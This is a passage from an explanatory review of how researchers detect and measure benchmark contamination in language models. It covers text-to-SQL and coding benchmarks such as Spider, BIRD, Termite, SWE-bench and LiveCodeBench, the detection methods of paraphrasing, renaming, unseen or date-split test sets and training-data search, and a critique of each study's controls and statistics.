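Safarzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have partly memorised the older benchmarks. They checked several other explanations. The distant paraphrases were not much longer than the close ones. Accuracy still fell with rank among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. In the failures they inspected, the paraphrases had kept the words that point to tables and columns. Changing the models' sampling temperature, which controls how random their answers are, did not alter the trend.

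They also had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, write the Spider paraphrases. Accuracy again fell steadily, but not as far. The three models in this test solved 76% to 77% of the original questions. By rank 10, GPT-OSS-20B had lost 7.9 points, Llama 3.3 70B 8.0 and o3-mini 6.2, well below the 10 to 15 points lost with GPT-5's paraphrases. Much of the size of the drop therefore seems to depend on which model writes the paraphrases.

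### Other explanations for the slope

Kendall's tau measures how steady a decline is, regardless of its size. If accuracy in the five-rank example had changed by −0.1, −0.3, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5 points, τ would still be −0.8. Tau can also miss a large effect. A model that depended on the exact original wording might lose 20 points at rank 1 and no more at later ranks, which would give a τ near zero.

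Safarzadeh and colleagues expect a model that has memorised the test data to score steadily on close paraphrases and much worse on distant ones. Results on SParC and CoSQL fit this pattern better than those on Spider, where accuracy falls from the first rank onward, yet Spider has the strongest τ. Anyone using the method should therefore look at the whole curve rather than τ alone.

Faulty paraphrases could account for part of the loss. In a check of 300 Spider pairs, human annotators judged "more than 85%" of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals. If 12% of paraphrases differ in meaning from the originals, a model that solves 77% of the original questions could lose about 9 points from those paraphrases alone, which is comparable to the measured drops.

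The share of good paraphrases did not vary systematically between ranks 1, 5 and 10. A constant error rate would lower the whole curve without making it slope, so it cannot explain the trend. But the check covered only 100 pairs per rank. If the true error rate were 10% at rank 1 and 18% at rank 10, a sample that small would often miss the difference, and the extra errors would produce some slope.

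One published failure shows how this happens. The Spider question "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?" needs the SQL keyword DISTINCT, which removes repeated rows. The paraphrase at rank 3 has "unique countries" instead, and the model leaves the keyword out. The rewording may have stopped the model from recalling a memorised item, but it certainly removed a plain hint, since the original question contains the keyword itself. At rank 8 the question becomes how many countries there are. The model correctly writes a query that counts them, and the scorer marks it wrong because the gold query lists them.

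GPT-5 probably introduced errors like this because it worked from the SQL. Safarzadeh and colleagues' overview of the method lists the original question among GPT-5's inputs, but their published prompt has no place for it. The paraphrases can therefore lose any detail of the question that the gold query omits. One BIRD question asks about active and closed District Community Day Schools in Alpine County, California. All ten paraphrases ask about active or closed schools in general, most likely because the gold query is missing the condition on the type of school. A model that reads the original question carefully would then be marked wrong on it but right on the paraphrases.

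Information can also pass from the gold query into the new questions. Another BIRD question asks about schools under the Elementary School District, which the database stores as code 52. The paraphrases mention the code, so the model no longer has to connect the district to it. Such changes make the BIRD paraphrases easier than the originals at every rank. They could hide a drop on BIRD, but would not flatten a slope by themselves.

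The argument depends mostly on the comparison between benchmarks. Safarzadeh and colleagues reason that a general weakness with unusual wording would show up on BIRD too. That treats BIRD as the unseen set in a difference-in-differences comparison, but BIRD was already public when developers trained some of these models. It also differs from Spider in difficulty, question style and the hints given with each question. The four release dates also provide less evidence of an age pattern than they suggest, because SParC and CoSQL reuse Spider's databases, which in effect leaves one older family of benchmarks and one newer one.

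Safarzadeh and colleagues say in their limitations that the link with age is correlational. Their abstract in the conference proceedings makes a stronger claim, that BIRD is apparently "largely uncontaminated", which the results do not support. A flat curve would also be expected from a model that has memorised an answer and recognises the question in any wording, and Claude Opus 5.5 later recited many of BIRD's gold queries without seeing a schema.

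A better control would use new questions in Spider's style on new databases, paraphrased by the same model with the same prompt. If accuracy fell just as steadily on these paraphrases, the decline on Spider would not be evidence of memorisation.

### Renaming a whole repository

In a SWE-bench task, the names in the project's code can jog a model's memory as easily as the wording of the issue. *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, whose recall experiment found signs of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model, also tests what happens when the familiar surroundings disappear. Its system, SchrodingerRepo, changes a task at four levels:

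- **Issue text:** A language model rewrites the description of the bug, and a second one checks that nothing essential is missing.
- **Names:** Files, modules, classes and functions get new names throughout the project. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translates between the old and new names while the model works, so the real code still runs.
- **Order:** Functions and classes swap places within a file where that does not affect the program.
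- **Code:** A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

For the last two levels, the researchers ran each project's tests on the changed code. They kept a version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and those that exposed the bug still failed. They made three versions of every task and averaged the results.

| Model | Original | New issue text | New names | New order | New code | All four |
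|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not run | not run | not run | not run | 42.3% |

With all four changes, the share of solved tasks fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the models that attempted all 500 tasks. Gemini's share fell by 14.4 points, but this drop is not comparable with the others because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

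Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue did not lower the scores of two of the models. In De Koning and colleagues' experiment, renaming alone seldom hurt performance, probably because the task was different. De Koning and colleagues gave the model the faulty function, while a SWE-bench agent has to search for it by name among thousands of others.

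The agents' behaviour supports this. On tasks with all four changes, DeepSeek-v4-Flash took an average of 100 actions instead of 46, and it used more than 80% of the extra actions to explore the project. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

These results show that the models benefit from familiarity with Django, which they could have without having seen the test. Django's code is widely available on the web, and a programmer who had used it for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. This familiarity helps a company that works on Django but not one with private code, so the SWE-bench score overstates how well the model will do on private code, even if the training data contained no gold patches.

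New names can also make a project harder to understand for a reader with no memory of it. Any programmer can tell from the name `QuerySet` that the class has to do with database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. To measure this effect on unseen tasks, the researchers used 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark, that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both before and after the changes. The researchers conclude that the changes do not make tasks harder to solve.

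That is a weak control, because a solve rate of 17.27% is only 19 tasks out of 110. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or about 24% of the tasks it had solved. The same proportional loss on the newer set would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. If ten tasks changed their result between two runs by chance, the total could move by about six in either direction. The control does make it unlikely that the changes lowered scores by 11 points everywhere, since that would have meant losing 12 of the 19 tasks.

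The number of actions is more informative than the number of solved tasks, because every task contributes to it. GPT-5.4-mini needed 76% more actions on SWE-bench tasks after they were changed, but only 8% more on newer tasks changed the same way. Among the newer tasks, the increase was larger for those from old, widely used projects. Both results suggest that the model relied on familiarity with well-known code, but neither shows that it knew the test's patches.

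To distinguish the two, an auditor could apply the same renaming to recent issues from the same projects. The model's training would have covered Django equally well for both sets but could have included the patches only for the older one. If renaming lowered the score more on the old issues than on the new ones, the extra drop would suggest that the model had memorised the test itself. For Spider, the auditor could write new questions for the existing databases, then rename the tables and columns for both old and new questions.

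### When recall survives the rewrite

A model's score can drop after a rewrite even when it was not recalling the test data. Recall can also go unnoticed because the score does not drop, and Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much recall a rewrite can miss. Singh built 2,048 new SQL and Python tasks, each with one gap in the program and four possible values to fill it. An arbitrary key in the task determines which value is right, so a model without that information can only guess and scores about 25%.

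Singh then fine-tuned two copies of each model and taught each copy the right values for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one copy had therefore seen the answer and the other had not. The second copy approximates what real audits lack, an otherwise identical model that has not seen the answer. The gain from exposure is the difference in accuracy between the two copies.

| Model and language | Gain on the original task (points) | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming |
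|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Rewording the SQL tasks removed only 0.35 points of Gemma's 10.66-point gain. An auditor who used the difference in differences to estimate the inflation would have put it at about a third of a point and missed the rest. Renaming the schema removed about half of Gemma's gain on SQL and none of Mistral's.

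These tasks favour recall more than real ones do. The key stayed the same in every version, and both copies had to choose from four values rather than write a whole query. The exposure also came from fine-tuning with many repetitions. But a real benchmark can contain something similar to the key, such as an unusual set of tables or a rare name in the question. Spider-Realistic, for example, changes the questions but leaves those cues and the gold queries intact.

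Stronger rewrites do not reliably solve the problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark, from swapping synonyms to translating it into Chinese. They took ten models that appeared clean, trained them on five benchmarks (none of them for coding) and scored each rewrite on two properties:

- **Fidelity:** the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite.
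- **Contamination resistance:** the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original test.

No rewrite resisted memorisation significantly better than the unchanged test across all five benchmarks, and none did well at both resisting memorisation and preserving the original test. A light rewrite leaves the memorised answer usable, while a heavy one produces a different test. The study compared results question by question because a rewrite might bring a contaminated model's average score back to its clean level while the model passes a completely different set of questions.

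### Reworded, newly sampled and related tests

If a model can still recognise a reworded item, the next step is to replace the item. Dekoninck and colleagues organise their *ConStat* method around how far a model's advantage reaches, and compare the original benchmark with three kinds of reference test:

| Reference test | What a gap suggests | A text-to-SQL version |
|---|---|---|
| The same items, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording | Paraphrases of Spider's questions |
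| New items of the same kind | The model knows the particular items | New questions written by Spider's rules |
| A related benchmark | The model's skill is specific to one benchmark | Another text-to-SQL benchmark |

They use "contamination" for all three kinds of gap, and define it as an inflated score that does not carry over, regardless of what the training data contains. So a model can also count as contaminated if a developer chose it because it happened to do well on a benchmark.

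*ConStat* corrects for difficulty with a group of other models. From their scores on both tests, it fits a curve H that predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the reference test. The estimated effect is

δ = S(original) − H(S(reference))

where S is the model's score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test. Other models at that level score about 37% on the original benchmark, but this one scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. Without the correction, the gap would have looked like 12 points.

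Dekoninck and colleagues validated the method on models they had contaminated themselves, using four general benchmarks. Rewording detected contamination in 41 of the 46 models trained on the original items. New items detected it in 60 of 61 models, a group that also included models trained on reworded copies. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, the models that rewording missed were those trained on reworded copies or trained on the original items only once. Both situations are more likely in practice than repeated training on the exact test.

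Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis shows the same problem. After correction, models trained on reworded items scored 9.1 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases, so they appeared uncontaminated under the usual check. When Xiao and Cheng compared the paraphrases with newly written items instead, they found a gap of 33.4 points.

The results for public models are similar. Among 20 reference models from well-known developers, Dekoninck and colleagues found none that depended on exact wording, but they found four cases in which a model did better on the original items than on new ones. Rewording the questions alone would have missed all four cases. In one of them, Mistral 7B scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K than its results on new items predicted.

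Score gaps between related benchmarks are harder to interpret, because two benchmarks always differ in more than their items. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model had an estimated effect of 36 points on GSM8K when the reference was another mathematics test, MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format was responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA required an immediate choice between options, which may have handicapped a model trained to reason in steps. A gap between Spider and BIRD could also have causes other than memorisation, such as larger databases or messier values.

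The correction also misses memorisation that all the models share, because it compares them only with each other. If they have all memorised Spider to the same extent, the curve H includes the inflation and δ is zero. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording barely changed the ranking of 47 public models on the four benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.997. That helps someone choosing between those models, but a company can't use it to predict how many correct queries to expect on its own database, because the scores could all be too high by the same amount.

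## Testing on data the model cannot have seen

To catch memorisation that all models share, an auditor can test a model on questions it had no chance to memorise and compare the result with its score on the public benchmark. Call the score a model would have had without any leak its clean score. By the definition of inflation,

public score − unseen score = (inflation on public test − inflation on unseen test) + (clean score on public test − clean score on unseen test)

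The gap between a model's scores on a public test and an unseen test equals the inflation from memorisation only if the unseen score is not also inflated and a model that had seen neither test would score the same on both. Researchers can keep a test unseen by using problems published after the model's training data was collected, or by keeping the test private. Matching the difficulty of the two tests is harder, and most studies are weak on this point.

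### Three kinds of unseen set

| Kind | Why the model cannot have trained on it | What makes it comparable | How it stops being unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written | People create the databases and questions from scratch | The same writing rules, schema sizes, naming habits and difficulty | Someone publishes it, or researchers send it to a model's developer |
| Dated after the training cutoff | The items appeared after the training data ends | The same source, with steady difficulty over time, and a reliable cutoff date | Each new model has a later cutoff |
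| Permanently private | The owner never releases it | A random draw from the same pool as the public items | Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer |

A random split gives the closest match between public and private questions. If the makers of a benchmark write 2,000 questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private, the two halves differ only by chance. Even then, the gap between a model's scores on the two halves can understate how much training on the public half inflated its public score, because the model also learns the makers' habits, and that helps it on the private half.

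BIRD has a public development set and a hidden test set, but comparing a model's scores on the two can easily mislead. The benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists 38 entries up to July 2024 with scores on both sets, and 37 of them did better on the hidden one. Memorising the public set would have the opposite effect. Faulty gold queries explain part of the pattern. In September 2023 the BIRD team corrected errors in the development set, which raised ChatGPT's score there from 37.2% to 42.2%, moving it from below its hidden-set score of 39.3% to above it. Even the corrected score is doubtful, since Jin and colleagues later found errors in more than half of a BIRD subset.

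Some developers keep only the answers private. BIRD-CRITIC, a set of SQL debugging tasks, has a version for which people have to fill in a form to receive the solutions and test code by email. This keeps crawlers from collecting the answers, but a model could still learn the questions.

### How Termite compares with Spider

Ranaldi and colleagues built an unseen test set called Termite to find out whether GPT-3.5's results on Spider depended on memorisation. They made ten databases by hand, without adapting anything from the web, and wrote 202 questions, about five per difficulty level for each database. They copied the plain style of Spider's questions, made sure the schema was enough to answer them, and matched the schemas to Spider's development set.

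| | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 20 | 10 |
| Tables per database | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Columns per table | 5.46 | 5.56 |
| Foreign keys per column | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Column names made of several words | 63% | 51% |
| Abbreviated column names | 10% | 12% |

To check whether the questions in Spider and Termite were equally hard, Ranaldi and colleagues gave 20 random questions from each benchmark to ten people who knew SQL. For each question, the participants saw a diagram of the database and tried to pick the correct query from three options. They averaged 91% on Spider and 94% on Termite, while random guessing would score 33%. The researchers conclude that the two benchmarks are equally hard.

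When scores are this close to the maximum, a difference in difficulty between the benchmarks would be hard to detect. People also only had to recognise a correct query, which is easier than writing one, as the model had to. One wrong option was always the most similar query from the same benchmark. Spider has about five times as many queries to choose from as Termite, so its wrong options were probably closer to the right answer. People could therefore have scored equally well on both even if Termite's questions were harder.

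Language is another possible difference. Most of Termite's databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` (pharmacy) and `voli` (flights). If the tables and columns are in Italian too, a model trained mostly on English would do worse on them, regardless of what it had memorised. The human check would probably not reveal this, since most of the research team works in Rome and the participants are likely to read Italian.

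### Guessing hidden column names

Ranaldi and colleagues first tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorised Spider's schemas. They hid a quarter of the column names in each table, removed the sample rows and prompted the model to fill in the gaps. It restored an average of 33.4% of the names in Spider and 13.2% in Termite. Differences in naming don't explain the gap, since Spider has more multi-word names, which are harder to restore exactly.

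The results varied widely between databases. GPT-3.5 restored every hidden name in two of Spider's databases and none in six others. It restored none in six of Termite's ten databases. One of the perfect scores was for `network_1`, the database of school pupils used for the question "What is Kyle's id?" It has three small tables, so the test probably hid only about one name in each. Without the two perfect scores, Spider's average would be about 25%.

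Ranaldi and colleagues report the averages as 33.4 ± 33.0 and 13.2 ± 18.7. Their list of results for individual databases, which covers 19 of Spider's 20, shows that the ± figures are standard deviations across databases. The standard error of the gap is therefore

√(33.0²/20 + 18.7²/10) ≈ 9.5 points

The gap of 20 points is just over two standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 40. GPT-3.5 probably did know Spider's column names better, but the interval is too wide to show by how much. Spider's 40 test databases are now public, so an auditor could compare all 60 databases with 60 newly built ones. If the results varied as much as they did here, the standard error would fall to about 5 points.

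Even a certain result would say little about inflation, because an ordinary text-to-SQL prompt contains the column names anyway.

### Accuracy with and without keys and sample rows

Ranaldi and colleagues next had GPT-3.5 write the queries. They gave it the full schema with keys and sample rows, let it describe the database, and then asked each question in a separate conversation. They scored the queries by test-suite accuracy, averaged over databases.

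They then repeated the test without the foreign keys and without the sample rows, whose matching values could reveal how the tables link. They call this adversarial table disconnection. A model that remembers Spider should be able to fill in some of the missing information there but not in Termite, so its performance should drop more on Termite, the unseen set. This is the opposite of a rewording test, where memorisation should cause a larger drop on the public set.

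| Difficulty | Spider, full prompt | Termite, full prompt | Drop on Spider without keys and rows (points) | Drop on Termite (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1% | 74.0% | −1.0 | 12.0 |
| Medium | 77.2% | 67.1% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Hard | 48.8% | 28.3% | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| Extra hard | 30.9% | 31.1% | 2.0 | 2.2 |

With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 did better on Spider at three of the four difficulty levels. The gap is a little over two standard errors on easy and hard questions, and about one on medium questions. It averages 11.6 points over the four levels.

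The results for extra hard questions don't fit well with the idea that GPT-3.5 recalled whole queries. It solved fewer than a third of these questions, so memorised answers could have raised its score the most here, yet it did no better on Spider than on Termite. GPT-3.5 may have memorised only the shorter queries, but a difference in difficulty or language between the two benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

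Removing the foreign keys and sample rows doesn't clearly show whether GPT-3.5 had memorised Spider. Its accuracy fell more on Termite than on Spider for easy and hard questions, as expected from memorisation, but fell more on Spider for medium ones. The difference is largest for the easy questions, which Ranaldi and colleagues define as involving only one table. A query on one table doesn't need a foreign key, so memorising how Spider's tables link can't explain the smaller drop on its easy questions. GPT-3.5 may have memorised how values are written in Spider's databases, which the sample rows would otherwise have shown, or the difference may be chance.

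The question counts are small enough for chance to affect the results. Each Termite database seems to have five easy questions, so the 12-point drop amounts to six questions, four of them in just two databases. On hard questions, accuracy without the keys and rows fell on two Termite databases, rose from 0% to 50% on one, and did not change on the other seven. On Spider, accuracy on medium questions about `flight_2`, the database with the Alton airport item, fell from 77% to 47%. GPT-3.5 had also failed to restore any of that database's hidden column names, so it shows no sign of having memorised the database.

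GPT-3.5 had probably seen some of Spider's schemas, and it scored 11.6 points higher on Spider than on Termite, a similar new benchmark. Contamination may have inflated the Spider score by some or all of that gap, but Termite may also be harder. This evidence is therefore too weak to support Ranaldi and colleagues' conclusion that contamination is the main reason GPT-3.5's text-to-SQL scores were too high. Claude Opus 5.5 later recited gold queries for Spider-Realistic, which is far stronger evidence of recall, though for a different model.

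For audits of models trained since 2024, it is safer to treat Termite as public. Ranaldi and colleagues distribute it encrypted so that crawlers can't read it, but they print the password in a footnote to their paper. Anyone building a training set could therefore open the files, as could an AI agent with web access, although the encryption may still prevent accidental copying, which was its purpose. Ranaldi and colleagues also had to send Termite's questions and schemas to OpenAI to run their experiments.

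### Splitting a benchmark by date

Programming contests supply new problems every week, each with a known date. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 of these problems, published between May 2023 and May 2024 on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It compares a model's results on problems from before and after the model's training cutoff, or its release date if the developer gives no cutoff.

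The clearest sign of contamination came from DeepSeek's models, released in September 2023. The 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September. Chance can't explain a drop that large, even with only about 18 problems a month.

The most likely explanation for this drop is that DeepSeek's training data contained LeetCode problems up to about August. Two comparisons make harder problems an unlikely cause. GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in April 2023, had seen none of the problems, and its results did not change much over the same months. If the September problems had been much harder, its score should have fallen too. DeepSeek's results on AtCoder were also fairly steady, so the drop did not come from a general limit to its skill.

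Other results are less clear. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode fell for problems published since November 2023, which Jain and colleagues give as its cutoff. Mistral's code model Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. If those figures cover all three websites and the problems are spread evenly over the months, the 8-point drop has a standard error of more than 4 points, so it could be due to chance. Scores for the Claude 3 models, which have a cutoff of August 2023, showed no sharp change, which suggests that the models either had not trained on the earlier problems or had not gained much from doing so.

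A publication date after the model's training cutoff guarantees only that the exact problem is new. Contest writers reuse standard ideas, so the model may have trained on a semantic duplicate from an earlier contest. Problems that are newer than one model may also be older than the next. The tracking site Codesota lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro Max at 93.5% on LiveCodeBench in April 2026, but that score covers the full test set, including problems older than the model. It therefore doesn't show how well the model solves unseen problems, although the benchmark still has a reputation for being free of contamination.

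### Older and newer datasets

Li and Flanigan applied the same idea to whole datasets. They tested whether each of 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, beat the majority baseline on each of 16 classification tasks released between 2009 and 2023. This baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. Models beat it significantly more often on datasets released before the models' training data ended. On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat it by a significant margin.

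Newer datasets might be harder, so Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as the mathematics test GSM8K. They also looked at how well smaller models did after fine-tuning on each dataset, and found that release year explained only 0.1% of the variation in accuracy.

This is a good control for how hard a task is to learn, but a zero-shot model has only the prompt to work from. Several of the newer datasets are specialised, such as FOMC, on statements by the US central bank, and NLI4Wills, on legal wills. Fine-tuning gives a model examples of how the annotators applied the labels, which a zero-shot model has to infer. Difficulty for zero-shot models may therefore change differently over time than difficulty for fine-tuned models. The samples are also small, with four newer datasets for GPT-3.5 and three for LLaMA.

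Comparing two versions of GPT-3 partly controls for differences in difficulty between older and newer datasets. Scores rose from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. Both versions answered the same questions, so a fixed difference in difficulty can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. Contamination could explain it, but so could general training on tasks that resemble the older datasets.

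Li and Flanigan also asked the models for Spider queries without giving them the schema, and counted how many matched the gold query exactly. Models with more matches had higher execution accuracy when given the schema, with a correlation of 0.88. A more capable model is better at both guessing table names and writing SQL, so some correlation would appear even without contamination. Li and Flanigan say they can't tell how much contamination raised the scores.

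### LiveSQLBench

BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) is the text-to-SQL benchmark closest to LiveCodeBench. Each release has new databases and tasks, some public and some hidden, and the hidden part becomes the public part of the next release. The team also changes some business rules between releases, so a model that relies on a memorised rule will get the new version wrong.

| Release | Databases | Tasks | What changed |
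|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Lite, May 2025 | 18 | 270 | First version |
| Base-Full v1, September 2025 | 22 | 600 | More natural questions that need more reasoning, and messier data |
| Large-v1, March 2026 | 18 | 480 | About 1,000 columns per database |

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking for the first two releases combined. It solved 39.4% of the tasks when it wrote the SQL directly and 41.6% when it worked as an agent through OpenHands, a system that lets a model run commands. GPT-5 solved 31% and GPT-4o 21%. In June 2026, the tracking site LLM Stats listed MiniMax M3 at 40.2%. Stronger models have come out since then.

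These scores are far below the 91.2% that an agent system reached on Spider in 2025, but the tasks are very different. The gold queries in Base-Lite average 360 tokens, about 20 times as many as Spider's. A third of its tasks involve changing the database rather than retrieving data from it. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) explains that the tasks also come with a knowledge base in which definitions depend on one another, so a model may have to combine several of them before it can write the query.

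Two releases of the same benchmark can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 47.8% of Base-Lite and 31.1% of Base-Lite and Base-Full v1 combined, which works out at 23.7% of Base-Full v1 alone. It can't have trained on either release, because it came out in January 2025, before both. Without this control, an auditor who saw the same 24-point drop in a newer model could have taken it as proof that the model had memorised the older release.

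Whether the benchmark is free of contamination also depends on which model is tested. Both releases in the ranking were public before Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Other researchers also reuse the tasks, and each new version is another copy that may end up in training data. *BIRD-INTERACT*, for example, turns them into conversations in which the model has to ask for missing information. For a sound comparison, the auditor needs a release newer than the model's training data and an older model to measure how much harder that release is.

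### Lower scores on a successor benchmark

A lower score on a successor benchmark does not measure how inflated the old scores were, because the tasks change too. This applies to Spider 2.0 and, more recently, to SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks, like the old ones, come from the history of real software projects, but they are longer and meant to be more realistic.

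According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Suppose that, at the start of this period, a model solved 70% of SWE-bench Verified and 23% of SWE-Bench Pro. Treating the whole 47-point gap as inflation would put its clean score on SWE-bench Verified at 23%, which is too low because even a clean model would score lower on SWE-Bench Pro's harder tasks. The later rise can't be used to work out how much of the gap was due to difficulty, because it combines improvements in the models with any contamination of SWE-Bench Pro.

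OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter examined the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share at about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

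Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the prompt doesn't mention, and some prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. A gap between scores on two benchmarks therefore also depends on how many broken tasks of each kind they contain.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means the model solved 587 tasks, but the agent-assisted review left only 531 that were not broken, so the model must have solved at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could account for about 30 of these, which leaves at least 26 that it solved despite a misleading or incomplete prompt or an overly strict test. Using the engineers' figures, that number is about 36. The model may have inferred the missing details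 from the surrounding code, or it may have memorised the original fix. To check for recall, an auditor could start by comparing the model's patches for these tasks with the gold patches.

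## Searching the training data, and planting test items in it

Developers can search their own training data for test items, and anyone can do the same with an open-data model, whose training data is public. Researchers with access to the training process can also train one copy of a model with the test items and one without. Comparing the two copies' scores measures directly how much training on the items inflates the test score, so researchers don't have to infer it from the model's outputs or token probabilities.

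### Matching strings

The usual way to search training data for test items is to look for identical runs of text. A typical filter removes any training document that shares an n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens) with a test item. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods that developers have disclosed. OpenAI looked for shared 13-grams for GPT-3 and shared stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Anthropic used 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5.

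A trivial change to a SQL query defeats all of these. Here is an invented gold query, followed by a copy with different table aliases:

`SELECT T1.name FROM singer AS T1 JOIN concert AS T2 ON T1.id = T2.singer_id WHERE T2.year = 2014`

`SELECT s.name FROM singer AS s JOIN concert AS c ON s.id = c.singer_id WHERE c.year = 2014`

The two queries do the same thing. Each has 18 words when split at spaces, but the longest sequence they share is three words (`FROM singer AS`), or 21 characters when compared character by character. Lowering the threshold to three words would catch the copy, but it would also flag tutorials that have a table of singers.

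An auditor can fix this by parsing both queries and replacing each alias with its table name before comparing them. Spider's exact-match script already ignores aliases, so it could also be used to search the training data, though it would still miss a copy that uses `NOT IN` where the gold query has `EXCEPT`. A filter can also miss very short queries that are copied unchanged. The gold query for Alton airport has nine words, so it contains no 13-gram, and a filter can only catch it together with the question or the text around it.

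Even so, string matching finds many leaked test items. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, searched public training data for the sentences of several translation tests and found about 10% of the items. They looked for matching 8-grams and counted an item as leaked if the longest match covered more than 70% of the sentence or of its translation.

### Matching programs

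In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public collections of training data, the GitHub part of the Pile and 60 GB of Python from the Stack, for programs that resemble the gold solutions of HumanEval and MBPP. They moved a window the length of each gold solution through the files one character at a time and scored each position by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two texts. They then ran the 500 closest matches to each solution through Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of two programs and ignores the names of variables and functions. The final score was the higher of the two similarity scores, with 100 for a perfect match.

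Edit distance and Dolos each found copies that the other missed. One MBPP solution appeared in the Stack almost word for word but commented out, so Dolos gave it 0 while edit distance gave it 91. Another solution, which checks whether all the numbers in a list differ, had the same structure as a function called `is_simple(graph)`.

The Stack contained perfect matches for 20.8% of MBPP's solutions and 18.9% of HumanEval's, although its makers had already used string matching to filter out both tests. The Pile contained perfect matches for 3.6% and 12.2%, respectively.

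Riddell and colleagues then checked whether the models did better on the matched questions, and whether those questions were simply easier. For MBPP, a model trained on the Pile can serve as a control, because only two of the 104 questions with a match in the Stack also had one in the Pile.

| Model | Training data | 104 MBPP questions matched in the Stack | Other 396 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
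| StarCoderBase-15.5B | The Stack | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | The Pile | 11.5% | about 22% |

CodeGen-NL did worse on the matched questions than on the rest, but StarCoderBase did far better. If StarCoderBase would otherwise have solved them at the same rate as the rest, the exposure accounts for about 8 points of its overall score of 41.6%. This is only an estimate, because the models differ in more than their exposure to these 104 solutions. The Stack may also contain more code of this general kind, which would help StarCoderBase without any copying. The same comparison isn't possible on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 questions matched in the Pile also had a match in the Stack.

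Two programs can match perfectly in structure and still do different tasks. Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function that counts the values at or below zero, when the gold solution counts positive numbers. This problem would be much worse in SQL, where the queries for "names of singers older than 20" and "titles of films longer than 90 minutes" have the same structure and differ only in names and values. A structural search for Spider's queries would have to keep the table and column names, or it would flag a large part of all the SQL on the web.

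Removing matched questions can also change how models compare. StarCoderBase led Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, by 23.8 points on the full MBPP test. The lead fell to 13.9 points when questions with a match score above 80 were removed. The order of the three model families that Riddell and colleagues tested did not change, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that rankings differed between contaminated and uncontaminated tests.

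### Searching by meaning

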